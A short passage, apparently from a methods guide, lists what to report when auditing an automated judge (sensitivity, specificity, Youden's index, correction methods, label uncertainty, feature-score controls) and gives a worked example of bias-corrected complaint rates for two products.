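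- sensitivity, specificity and Youden's index with intervals, for each text collection and, if possible, each description
- whether the results are raw or corrected, by which method, and whether the intervals include the uncertainty from the human labels
- for feature scores, the source of the positive and negative passages, the score with shuffled descriptions, and how much the score changes with a new sample of passages

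For the worked audit, the central result would read: "The judge found the complaint in 40% of A's reviews and 20% of B's. Correcting these rates with 400 reviews, each labelled by three people, gives estimates of 23% and 15%, a difference of 8 points (95% interval 3 to 13). The judge's specificity was 0.76 for A and 0.93 for B."
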